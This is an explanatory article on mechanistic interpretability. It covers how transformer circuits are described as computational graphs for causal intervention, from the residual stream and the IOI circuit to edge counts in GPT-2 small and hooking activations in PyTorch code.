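# Describing neural network circuits as graphs for causal intervention

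## What does it mean to describe a circuit as a graph?

In neural network research, a circuit is the part of a network that carries out one particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The term belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to reverse-engineer how a trained network computes its outputs. They usually describe a circuit as a graph. Its nodes stand for parts of the network, and its edges, drawn as arrows, stand for the routes by which one part's output reaches another. Researchers also use the graph to plan experiments, in which they change a node's value while the network runs and see what happens to the output.

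Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, so the basic vocabulary comes from there.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token that might come next a score called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. To get from the text to the logits, the model does a long series of calculations on vectors, which are lists of numbers. These calculations use weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every text. They produce activations, which are values that vary with the text being processed. The experiments relevant here change the activations but not the weights.

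The model first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel, followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block.

An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. At each position, it computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and all earlier ones. These comparisons produce weights that sum to one. The head uses them to average the value vectors at those positions, then transforms the average to produce its output. An MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to produce a larger set of values, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. GPT-2 small, a 2019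 model that much of this literature relies on, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

Neither kind of component overwrites the vectors it works on. It adds its output to them. If h stands for the vectors at the start of a layer, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and hands h″ to the next layer, where Attn(h) is the sum of what all the heads output. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. At any depth the stream equals the embeddings plus everything that earlier components have added. A head in the tenth layer can therefore pick up what a head in the second layer put there, with no help from the layers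 in between, provided that nothing has cancelled it out. After the last layer, one more matrix (the unembedding) turns the stream at the final position into logits.

The usual formula for attention stacks the results of all heads and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix, so it isn't obvious that a single head can count as a unit. Elhage and colleagues split the matrix into blocks, one for each head, which rewrites the product as a sum with one term per head. Each head then has its own output, which can be read off or replaced.

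These equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each component reads it. This is a common approximation and mostly harmless, because for a fixed input the rescaling is close to a linear adjustment.

### The computational graph and its subgraphs

A computational graph shows which computed quantities are used to compute which others. It is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that every edge points one way and no path along the edges returns to its starting point. A transformer's computation on a given text has this form because each component takes input only from earlier ones.

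A network with two components can show how such a graph behaves. It takes a single number, x, as input. Component A outputs 2x. Component B reads u = x + A, the sum of the input and A's output, and outputs u squared. The network's output is x + A + B. The sums act as the residual stream, since A and B each add their output to a running total, and B reads the total so far. The graph has four nodes (the input, A, B and the output) and six edges. The input feeds A, B and the output; A feeds B and the output; and B feeds the output.

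| Run | x | A | u | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Corrupted input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean input, A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean input, B set to 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A clean input produces the behaviour under study, and a corrupted input is a matched input altered so that the behaviour does not appear. Here the behaviour is the output 12.

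In the third row, setting A to 0 lowers the output by 10, although A's value on the clean input is only 2, because B also reads A and squares what it reads. Setting B to 0 lowers the output by 9, so the two losses total 19, which is more than the entire clean output. The loss from removing a node is therefore not that node's share of the output, and researchers cannot add such losses together. Experiments that change A's value for B alone, or for the output alone, can separate A's direct effect on the output from its effect through B.

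A circuit is a subgraph of the computational graph that someone claims accounts for one behaviour. The claim needs a test, and for that the subgraph has to produce an output by itself. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, arrange this through what they call knockouts: leave the circuit's nodes as they are, replace the activation of every other node with a value that carries no information about the task, and run the model. The result is the circuit's output. If zero serves as the replacement, the table already holds two such tests. A circuit consisting of A alone gives 3, a circuit consisting of B alone gives 2, and the full network gives 12. Neither is faithful, faithfulness being the degree to which a circuit by itself reproduces what the whole model does. (Zero is the simplest replacement, though not a neutral one. Wang and colleagues got noisy results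 with it and used average activations instead.)

### Why the graph counts as a causal model

This kind of graph supports causal claims because it has the form of a structural causal model, the standard mathematical object in the study of causation. Such a model consists of external variables, whose values come from outside the model; internal variables; a function that computes each internal variable from its parents, the variables with an arrow into it; and a probability distribution over the external variables. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) explains how a neural network fits this definition. The input text is the external variable, the activations and logits are the internal variables, and the operations in the network's code are the functions. In the toy network, the functions are 2x for A, (x + A)² for B, and x + A + B for the output.

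An intervention, written do(A = 0), replaces one variable's function with a constant. A now equals 0 whatever x is, so the arrow from x to A disappears. Every other function stays the same, and the network recomputes everything downstream of A. With x = 1, B becomes (1 + 0)² = 1 and the output becomes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, as in the table.

Intervening on a network differs from observing it. Suppose someone records the toy network's activations on many inputs without intervening. In that record, A is 0 only when x is 0, and the output is then also 0. The rule "whenever A is 0, the output is 0" would hold without exception, but it would be a bad guide to what A does, because forcing A to 0 while x is 1 gives an output of 2. The record does not separate the effect of A from the effect of x, which drives both A and the output.

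Real interpretability research has faced the same problem, mainly with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a tiny network that contains information it doesn't use. It takes three numbers i, j and k and has three internal units, which hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second unit and multiplies the other two by zero. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, but on the input (1, 2, 3) the output stays 6 whatever value that unit is set to.

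A neural network's computational graph is a causal model whose functions are written in the code. In most sciences, a causal model is a conjecture that researchers have to defend against hidden variables and missing data. Geiger and colleagues observe that a network is a completely closed and controlled system, so these problems do not arise. Researchers can run the same sentence through the same model twice and change exactly one activation the second time. This is like both giving a patient a drug and withholding it on the same day, which no doctor can do. It is still a conjecture that a circuit, some small part of this graph, accounts for a behaviour.

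The causal reading concerns only the network's own workings, and McGrath and colleagues explicitly disclaim any suggestion that the network has learned causal facts about the world. It also doesn't make every intervention easy to interpret. When they replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with values from other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more than before and partly compensated for the change. The measured effect was real, but it occurred in the altered network, so a small drop in the output after a layer is knocked out is weak evidence that the layer did little in the intact network.

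### From vision models to the IOI circuit

The word "circuit" came into this literature from work on images. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and defined a circuit as a set of features together with the weighted edges between them in the original network. It defined a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, often just a single neuron. Its clearest example is a family of neurons that respond to curved boundaries, each at its own orientation. The network builds them mainly from cruder curve detectors and line detectors in earlier layers. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects an early detector to a later one of the same orientation, and the strong positive weights in the grid trace out a curve. To check their understanding, the researchers also used it to set weights by hand, and the resulting detectors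 behaved much like the originals. *Zoom In* presented its general claim, that networks consist of features joined into intelligible circuits, as speculation.

An edge in that work is a weight, or a small block of weights, that one can look up directly. Transformers have no such weights between components several layers apart. In the residual-stream view of Elhage and colleagues, components are connected through a sum, so one can multiply the output weights of an earlier component by the input weights of a later one and treat the product as an edge between them. They studied only toy models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and called the lack of MLP blocks a major weakness. Even so, they found a two-head circuit that continues sequences that have already occurred in the text, and later work has returned to it many times. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of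 Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, illustrate it with a passage where the name "Dursley" has appeared once and the text has just reached a second "D". One head has recorded, at the earlier occurrence, that "urs" came after "D". The other, called an induction head, uses that record to raise the logit of "urs".

The causal strand originated separately, in research on language processing. Vig and colleagues adopted mediation analysis, which measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), an earlier version of the same work, gives the example of a drug's effect on health in a clinical trial. In a language model, the "treatment" is a change to the input, and the candidate mediators are neurons and attention heads. Their case study examined gender bias. The next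 year, Geiger and colleagues went further and asked whether the variables of a hypothesised algorithm have counterparts inside a network that respond to interventions in the same way.

Wang and colleagues combined the two lines of work in GPT-2 small, on a task they named indirect object identification (IOI). A clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". For the corrupted prompt, they kept the sentence pattern but used three unrelated names. An example with invented names is "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". Because no name is repeated, the sentence no longer determines who gets the drink. They measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name (Mary) minus that of the repeated name (John). Across 100,000 clean prompts, the average difference was 3.56, and the model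 gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

The task can be solved by finding the names, dropping any that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. The circuit that Wang and colleagues report follows these steps fairly closely. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Others, at the end of the sentence, use that signal to steer attention away from "John". A last group, the name mover heads, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. Including several supporting groups, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. That is 18% of the model's 144 heads, but the nodes of this graph are heads at particular token positions, and the circuit uses 1.1% of those.

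The IOI circuit became a standard reference case, and its gaps are also instructive. Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads and let the MLP blocks run as usual. Knocking out any one MLP block after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of these together left the model unable to do the task, so the circuit's 26 heads depend on MLP computation that the graph does not show. They also found backup heads, which take over the copying only when a researcher disables the regular name movers. They report that the circuit failed the hardest of their tests.

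Olah and colleagues used features as nodes, whereas Wang and colleagues mostly used whole attention heads, which they note is a coarser notion. A circuit in InceptionV1 was any set of connected features worth studying, but an IOI circuit is defined by a task, with a set of prompts and a score. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a procedure. The researcher chooses a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, divides the model into a directed acyclic graph, and then removes every edge that has little effect on the metric. One of the paper's tasks uses prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. For this task, the algorithm kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in its graph of GPT-2 small.

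Current definitions allow both components and learned features as nodes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the computational graph that is responsible for a given behaviour, and its nodes can be heads, MLP blocks, neurons or learned features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the directed acyclic graph of a fixed model computation. The nodes are components or features, the edges are directed connections that carry or transform information, and the parts "jointly contribute to a particular computation or model behaviour". Contributing to a behaviour is a weaker condition than being responsible for it. The survey's definition also covers two kinds of work that the literature tends to call by one name: finding the smallest set of components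 that reproduces a capability across a whole dataset, as Wang and colleagues did, and tracing how features lead to the model's answer on a single prompt.

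## What counts as a node, and which edges follow?

Finding a circuit requires first choosing the graph that contains it. The most common choice for a transformer is the component graph, in which each attention head and MLP block is a node, as are the input and the output. The edges follow from the residual stream, because every component reads from it and adds to it. Most finer divisions split the nodes or edges of this graph.

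### Unrolling the residual stream

A transformer with two layers, each with one head and one MLP block, is small enough to write out in full. Let x₀ stand for the embeddings, and let a₁, m₁, a₂ and m₂ stand for what the four components add to the stream. Then

a₁ = A₁(x₀)

m₁ = M₁(x₀ + a₁)

a₂ = A₂(x₀ + a₁ + m₁)

m₂ = M₂(x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂)

output = U(x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂)

where A₁, M₁, A₂ and M₂ are the functions that the components compute and U is the unembedding. Each bracket holds the residual stream at that depth, written as a sum of everything that has gone into it so far. Writing the stream this way is called unrolling it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, turn the result into a graph with a simple rule: wherever the computation has the form f(a + b), draw one edge from a to f and another from b to f. The five lines above give 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 edges,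 or 15 in all, and every component has a direct edge to every later one. In a model with several heads per layer, the heads of one layer run in parallel, so they have no edges to each other.

The model's code keeps one running total, which each component reads, instead of computing these long sums. The unrolled version is the same arithmetic, so the graph is exact, but other exact graphs are possible. Conmy and colleagues point out that a graph's connections must be faithful to the model's computation, but that this requirement does not determine what they are. For instance, each successive state of the running total could be a node. The first head would then reach the second MLP block only through a chain of these states, and no two components would share a direct edge. The choice of graph determines which effects count as direct and which as indirect.

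Leaving components out of the graph can also change which edges it has. The IOI circuit, for example, contains only attention heads. Suppose one head changes what an MLP block writes, and a later head picks up the change. In a graph of heads, this effect appears as a direct edge between the two heads, whereas the component graph has an edge into the MLP block and another out of it. Two papers can therefore report the same measurements but differ on whether there is an edge between two heads.

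### Virtual weights

The edges in the component graph correspond to products of weight matrices. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* using two operations. A component reads by multiplying the residual stream by a read matrix, and it writes by multiplying its internal result by a write matrix and adding the product to the stream. In an MLP block, the read and write matrices are the two on either side of the neurons.

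Call the internal results of the earlier components z₁, z₂ and so on, their write matrices W₁, W₂ and so on, and the read matrix of some later component R. What the later component receives is

R(x₀ + W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + …) = Rx₀ + (RW₁)z₁ + (RW₂)z₂ + …

The right-hand side has one term for each incoming edge. The matrix RW₁ is the read matrix times the first component's write matrix. Elhage and colleagues call this product the virtual weight of the edge. It acts like a layer of weights connecting the two components directly, although the model has no such layer. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 numbers at each position and a head works internally with 64, so the virtual weight from one head's output to another head's query is a 64 × 64 matrix. An MLP block has 3,072 neurons, so its virtual weight into a head's query is 64 × 3,072.

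A virtual weight can be zero or close to it. If a stream had only two numbers, and one component wrote only to the first while another read only the second, the product of their matrices would be zero. The component graph would still contain the edge, because its edges record which components could communicate given the model's order of computation. Finding out which edges a behaviour uses takes experiments. Tan and colleagues note that these experiments usually change the activations that pass along an edge and leave the weights unchanged.

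The linear part ends where the reading component begins. Everything nonlinear, such as the function that an MLP block applies to its neurons, happens inside a node. This has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to score edges one at a time. In the toy network with output x + A + B, B squares the sum of x and A, which is 3 on the clean input (x = 1, A = 2). If only the edge from x to B carries its corrupted value of 0, B falls from 9 to 4, a loss of 5. If only the edge from A to B does, B falls to 1, a loss of 8. If both do, B falls to 0, a loss of 9 and not 13. Tan and colleagues derive the general form of this discrepancy for two edges into the same reader. If the interventions change the two incoming terms by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by approximately

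Δ₁ᵀ Q Δ₂

where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the performance score with respect to the reader's input. The approximation holds for small changes. In the toy network Q is 2, Δ₁ is −1 and Δ₂ is −2, which gives 4, exactly the gap between 13 and 9. An edge's importance can thus depend on what the other edges into the same node are doing.

### Why a head has three inputs and one output

An MLP block has one read matrix, but an attention head has three, for its queries, keys and values. An earlier component can therefore connect to a head through three separate edges. The head has only one write matrix and one output, because its computation ends in a single vector per position.

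The query and key edges determine where the head attends, and the value edge determines what it takes from there. In the induction circuit, the earlier head writes information about the previous token to the residual stream, and the induction head reads it through its keys. If this information entered through the values instead, it would affect what the head copies but not where it attends. A graph that merges the three edges into one input per head cannot show this difference.

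Merging a head's query, key and value inputs is still common, sometimes only during evaluation. Tan and colleagues used InterpBench, a benchmark of small transformers whose circuits are known because each was trained to follow a given program. Its graphs keep the three inputs separate, but its evaluation code maps them back to one connection per head before scoring. A search method can therefore get full marks for an edge even if it identifies the wrong input.

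(A head also has what Elhage and colleagues called its QK and OV circuits, which are not circuits in the sense used here. They are products of matrices within one head. The QK matrix combines the query and key matrices and determines where the head attends. The OV matrix combines the value and output matrices and determines what it writes.)

### Counting the edges in GPT-2 small

These rules determine the size of the graph. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, numbered here from 0 to 11. Each layer adds 13 sources to the stream (12 heads and an MLP block), so a head in layer l can read from the input and from 13l earlier components. The MLP block in the same layer can also read from that layer's 12 heads. The output reads from the input and every head and MLP block.

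| Reader | Sources in layer l | Sum over 12 layers | Inputs per layer | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, with separate query, key and value inputs | 1 + 13l | 870 | 36 | 31,320 |
| Heads, with one merged input | 1 + 13l | 870 | 12 | 10,440 |
| MLP blocks | 13 + 13l | 1,014 | 1 | 1,014 |
| Output | all 157 sources | – | – | 157 |

The total is 31,320 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491 edges with separate head inputs, and 10,440 + 1,014 + 157 = 11,611 with merged ones. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, give the same count as a formula for any number of layers B and heads per layer H:

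[(H+1)B + 1] + Σ { 3H[(H+1)i + 1] + [(H+1)i + 1 + H] }, summed over i from 0 to B − 1

The first bracket counts the edges into the output, and the two terms in the sum count the edges into heads and into MLP blocks. When B and H are both 12, the total is 32,491 edges.

Published edge totals for GPT-2 small nevertheless differ. Conmy and colleagues round theirs to 32,000. Chen and colleagues give no total alongside their results, but they report that one subgraph with 1,158 edges is 3.56% of the graph and another with 1,289 edges is 3.97%. Both percentages are consistent with a total of 32,491 edges.

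An edge count of 32,923 is often quoted for the code behind ACDC, the search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues. This is 432 more than 32,491, or three more for each of the 144 heads. The code most likely represents a head's query, key and value inputs as separate nodes and counts the link from each into the rest of the head. Those links lie inside a component, so they are not routes through the residual stream. Treating MLP blocks the same way would add another 12, for 32,935, so the count evidently leaves those out. Splitting the input into two nodes, one for tokens and one for positions, would not explain the difference, because it would add 445 edges (432 to the head inputs, 12 to the MLP blocks and one to the output). The explanation based on query, key and value inputs is inferred from arithmetic, but nothing else in the graph numbers exactly 432.

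In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) count (12 × 13 × 11 × 12)/2 = 10,296 possible edges. This equals the number of edges from earlier heads and MLP blocks into heads, with one merged input per head. It omits the 144 edges from the input to the heads and all edges into MLP blocks and the output. These omissions largely fit their purpose, which is to explain why heads attend where they do, and they acknowledge that their circuits do not trace what caused an MLP block to write what it did. But their method allows the token embeddings as a source, so the graph they search has slightly more than 10,296 edges.

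These differences affect any circuit size reported as a percentage. On the task with years, ACDC kept 68 of 32,491 edges, or 0.21%. Out of the merged total of 11,611, 68 edges would be 0.59%, although merging might also reduce the 68.

The number of edges also determines how much computation and memory a search needs. By Wei and colleagues' formula, that number grows roughly with the square of the total number of heads. A model with 24 layers and 24 heads per layer would have 506,629 edges, almost 16 times as many as GPT-2 small. When Wei and colleagues switched on edge search in DiscoGP, a method that learns which edges and weights to keep, the speech model HuBERT no longer fitted on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

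The researchers responded by cutting some of the long-range residual connections out of the search. On a test with 24 consonants, the circuits found in HuBERT classified 79.4% of the sounds correctly with all connections in place, and 71.3% without the residual connections that feed queries, keys and values. With the same cuts, accuracy in Wav2Vec 2.0, another speech model, rose from 81.2% to 83.6%. When the researchers also cut the connections that feed the MLP blocks, accuracy fell to 8.3% in HuBERT and 35.7% in Wav2Vec 2.0. Guessing would give about 4%. So a smaller graph can do nearly as well, but that depends heavily on which edges are removed.

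### Where normalisation belongs

In most transformers, layer normalisation or a simpler variant divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before each component receives it. That size depends on everything in the stream, so the contributions of different components may no longer seem separate.

The usual solution is to place the normalisation inside the reading node. The edges then carry the raw outputs of earlier components, and the node adds them up, normalises the sum, and performs the rest of its computation. Tan and colleagues explain that this keeps the graph exact, because each node still computes a definite function of a sum of incoming terms.

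Normalisation causes more trouble for the virtual weights. Suppose a stream holds two numbers, and one component writes (3, 0) to it while another writes (0, 4). The sum is (3, 4), and dividing by its root mean square, about 3.54, turns the first component's 3 into 0.85. Without the second component, the sum is (3, 0), its root mean square is about 2.12, and the reader receives the same 3 as 1.41. In a model with normalisation, a virtual weight therefore describes an edge only up to a scale factor that changes with the input. The normalisation's fixed multipliers don't cause this problem, because one can absorb them into the read matrix. Tan and colleagues avoided the problem by using models without normalisation, so their linear edge maps are exact, unlike those for GPT-2.

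Some models also normalise what a component writes. In Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, each layer normalises the output of its attention and the output of its MLP before adding them to the stream. This changes little for an MLP block, because its node can include the extra step. It is an obstacle for heads, because the model sums the outputs of all the heads in a layer before normalising. How much one head contributes to the stream then depends on what the other heads in that layer produced, so the rule that heads in the same layer do not affect each other no longer holds.

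There are two reasonable solutions. One is to add a node to each layer that collects the heads' outputs and normalises them. The resulting graph is exact, but each head has only one outgoing edge, to the collecting node, and only that node connects to later layers. At GPT-2 small's size, the graph would shrink from 32,491 edges to 5,509 and could no longer show that one particular head feeds another. The other solution is to record the scale factor during an ordinary run and hold it fixed, which separates the heads' contributions again and restores the full set of edges. This describes the recorded run exactly, because the scale is a known number. But if someone changes a head's output, the real model would recompute the scale and the frozen version would not, so their results can differ. Franco and colleagues include Gemma 2 2B among their models and describe the stream as a sum of the outputs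 of individual components, which for this model assumes some such choice.

### Parallel blocks and shared keys

In GPT-2, the MLP block of a layer reads the stream after that layer's heads have written to it. Some models run the two side by side instead:

h′ = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h)

The MLP block now reads the same h as the heads in its layer, so it doesn't receive their output. This removes the 12 edges from heads to MLP block in each layer, or 144 in a model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, and the total falls from 32,491 to 32,347. Pythia-160M, which Franco and colleagues also studied, is a model of this kind with these dimensions. Someone who reused GPT-2's edge list for Pythia-160M would be testing 144 edges that do not exist.

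Grouped-query attention changes the head inputs instead. Several heads keep separate queries but share one set of keys and one set of values, which saves memory when the model runs. If the 12 heads in each layer shared four sets of keys and values, each layer would have 12 query inputs, four key inputs and four value inputs, for a total of 20 instead of 36. The graph would then have 20 × 870 = 17,400 edges into heads and 18,571 edges in total.

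Sharing also limits experiments on a single head, because changing a shared key affects every head in the group. Some code copies the shared keys for each head before using them, so a researcher can alter one head's copy without changing the others. This experiment is well defined, but it puts the network into a state that no residual-stream input could produce, because the model computes those keys only once. Researchers therefore need to record whether they chose four key nodes or 12 for the graph.

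### Splitting nodes by token position

The component graph does not represent where in the text a component acts. A head is one node, whether it matters at the second "John" in an IOI prompt or at the final "to". Cutting an edge removes it at every position. This is often too coarse. Wang and colleagues had already treated a head at each token position as a separate node.

Only attention heads move information between token positions, so an edge through the residual stream always joins two components at the same position.

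The IOI prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens. If every component has a copy at each position, and the output is read only at the last one, the graph grows from 32,491 edges to 452,833. Each head can also connect 105 pairs of positions, or 15,120 across the model. This graph can show, for example, that a head matters only where the name occurs for the second time, and a circuit can keep a component at one position without keeping it at the others.

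Besides enlarging the graph, giving each token position its own nodes makes it harder to average over a dataset. Position 10 is the second "John" in this prompt, but in a prompt with a longer opening it might be "the" or "store". Averaging makes sense only if each position plays the same role in every prompt, so researchers often use only prompts from a fixed template. *Position-Aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) loosens this restriction by defining spans, which are stretches of one or more tokens that have the same role in different prompts. A span might be the first name or the place, wherever it falls in the text, and the graph then has a node for each component at each span. The results depend on how well the prompts are divided into spans. A poor division groups tokens that the model processes differently, and a person or an automatic procedure has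 to choose the division before the search begins.

Franco and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt, which leaves nothing to align. The problem returns when they want to draw conclusions about many prompts, and the lists of edges they compare across prompts no longer include positions.

### Single neurons

Dividing an MLP block into its neurons makes the graph simpler in two ways. The connection between two neurons is a single positive or negative number, much like the weights between the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues studied in InceptionV1, whereas the connection between two components is a matrix whose shape depends on the kinds of components. The nodes are also all of the same type. Tan and colleagues mention both points as advantages for methods that learn from graphs.

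They nonetheless used the component graph, because the benchmarks they worked with define circuits over components. A graph of neurons is also much larger. GPT-2 small has 12 MLP blocks of 3,072 neurons each, and there are 66 ways to pair an earlier block with a later one. This gives 66 × 3,072², or about 623 million, edges between neurons, excluding attention heads. Tan and colleagues say that such graphs can exceed billions of edges even for relatively small language models. No method can test that many edges one by one, so a search at this level has to rely on estimates or begin with a small part of the model. Conmy and colleagues did study interactions between individual neurons, but in tiny transformers that a program had compiled from a known algorithm.

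### Channels within an edge

An edge between two components can also be too coarse. A head's output is a vector with many directions, and a later head may respond to one of them and ignore the rest. Franco and colleagues divide edges along these lines. Their starting point is the score that a head computes before deciding how much attention position d pays to position s. If x_d and x_s are the stream vectors at the two positions and Ω is the head's QK matrix, the score is x_dᵀΩx_s. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, so that

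x_dᵀΩx_s = Σ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

Each k is a channel with a direction uₖ on the query side, a matching direction vₖ on the key side, and a strength σₖ. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels. Since x_d is a sum of what earlier components wrote, each earlier component makes a separate contribution through each channel. The 10,296 edges in their count become 10,296 × 64 = 658,944 combinations of edge and channel.

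To find which combinations matter on a given prompt, Franco and colleagues estimate how much each contributes to the attention weight, then remove the largest contributors one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on how many tokens the head can attend to, and would be about 0.18 at the end of a 14-token IOI prompt. The removed combinations become the edges of the circuit. A single channel was usually enough to account for what one component sent to another. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges.

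The finer description revealed a difference that the coarser ones obscured. Franco and colleagues traced 3,000 IOI prompts with 15 different wordings and two name orders. The person who receives the object is named first in half the prompts ("When Mary and John…, John gave…") and second in the other half. They then grouped the circuits by similarity, comparing them by nodes, by edges, and by edges with channels, and the groups matched the prompt types better at each step. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order. Name mover head 9 in layer 9 appeared in the representative circuit for each order, but the signals reaching its query side pointed in nearly unrelated or opposing directions (their cosine similarity was negative). A graph of components would show the same head in both circuits, so a reader could conclude that the model does the same thing both times.

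Comparisons of this kind need caution because the similarity measure counts the elements two circuits share and weights them all equally. With 64 times as many elements, circuits can differ in more ways, including ways that don't matter for the answer. The negative similarity at the name mover head is better evidence than the grouping alone, because it reflects the content of the signal at a head known to matter for the task.

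Channels come directly from the model's weights, so unlike learned features they don't require a separately trained dictionary. Defining them takes some care in the many models that use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions. The matrix Ω, and therefore its channels, would then vary with the distance between the two tokens. Franco and colleagues fold the rotation into the stream vectors so that each head needs only one Ω, and they show that this reproduces the attention scores as long as the query and key matrices have full rank.

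A channel also has no obvious meaning. To label channels, Franco and colleagues had one language model propose a description from the 40 example texts in which a signal was strongest. A second model then judged whether the description fitted the top 20 of those texts and 20 random ones. For 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B, the second model accepted the description significantly more often for the strong examples than for the random ones. The test used no new examples of the signal, and the researchers call these interpretations suggestive, not conclusive. The division also applies only to attention scores, so it shows which parts of the stream made a head attend to a particular token but does not refine the edges into MLP blocks.

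## How does a node in the graph point to a module in the code?

To intervene on a node, a researcher has to find the matching numbers in the program that runs the model. Most research code uses PyTorch, a software library that represents a network as a tree of modules. A module is a piece of code, usually with its own weights, that takes tensors (arrays of numbers) and returns new ones. Programmers divide a network into modules for speed and convenience, so the modules only partly match the nodes of a component graph. For example, an MLP block usually has its own module, but an attention head does not.

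### Where a head is in GPT-2

In Hugging Face's implementation of GPT-2 small, the most widely used one, the module `transformer.h.8.attn` handles all 12 heads of layer 8. Inside it, a module called `c_attn` multiplies the normalised residual stream by a single matrix to produce every head's query, key and value. The output for each token is a row of 2,304 numbers: 768 for the queries, then 768 for the keys and 768 for the values. Each block of 768 holds 64 numbers per head, in head order. Counting heads and columns from 0, head 6 has its query in columns 384 to 447, its key in columns 1,152 to 1,215, and its value in columns 1,920 to 1,983.

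A head's output is harder to find because the program never computes it separately. Each head averages the values it attends to, which gives 64 numbers that most code calls z. The program joins the 12 z vectors end to end and multiplies them by one output matrix, in a module called `c_proj`. The result is a sum with one term per head, but the program computes only the total. Edges are hard to find for the same reason. The residual stream arrives at layer 8 as a single sum, and no tensor holds the part that came from a particular head in layer 5, so anyone who wants that part has to calculate it.

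The address of a node has three parts: the path to a module, a choice between its input and its output, and an index into the tensor. In the IOI prompt about Mary and John, the query of head 6 in layer 8 at the second "John" is in the output of `transformer.h.8.attn.c_attn`, at index `[0, 9, 384:448]`. The 0 selects the first prompt in the batch, the 9 selects the tenth token, and `384:448` selects the head's columns. A neuron in the same layer is in the input of `transformer.h.8.mlp.c_proj`, where the last index is the neuron's number, from 0 to 3,071.

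### Hooks, hook points and traced graphs

PyTorch lets users attach a function, called a hook, to any module. Whenever the module runs, PyTorch passes its input and output to the hook, and if the hook returns a tensor, that tensor replaces the output. A variant can replace the input instead. Hooks require no changes to the model's code, but they can read or change only a module's inputs and outputs.

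Many interesting values fall between modules. Llama and Gemma models, for example, have gated MLP blocks, which compute

output = down(act(gate(x)) × up(x))

where gate, up and down are matrix multiplications with a module each. The product inside the outer brackets holds the block's neuron activations, and none of the three modules returns it. A hook can still catch it as the input to the down module. If the programmer had written that last multiplication as a bare line of code, no hook on these modules could change the product for the rest of the run.

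TransformerLens, an open-source library for interpretability research, adds modules at the points in a model that researchers want to access. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes the basic unit, the HookPoint, as an identity module. It returns its input unchanged and has no effect until someone attaches a function. Each HookPoint has a name, such as `blocks.5.attn.hook_z`, so users don't have to search the module tree. If the function returns a tensor of the same shape, the model continues with that tensor, and if it returns nothing, the activation stays the same. A HookPoint can expose almost any value, including attention scores, but only where a developer has already placed one.

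graphpatch, another library, uses PyTorch's compiler to trace the model's individual operations on an example input. The result is a computational graph in the torch.fx format, with a node for every operation, and users can patch any intermediate tensor in it. In the library's own example, `transformer.h_17.mlp.act.mul_3` is a multiplication inside the activation function of the eighteenth layer. Such names depend on how someone wrote the function, because the number at the end counts multiplications. The compiler also can't handle all Python code. When it fails on a module, graphpatch falls back to that module's inputs, outputs and stored parameters, which is about what ordinary hooks offer. NNsight and pyvene also give access to activations, as part of broader systems for describing interventions.

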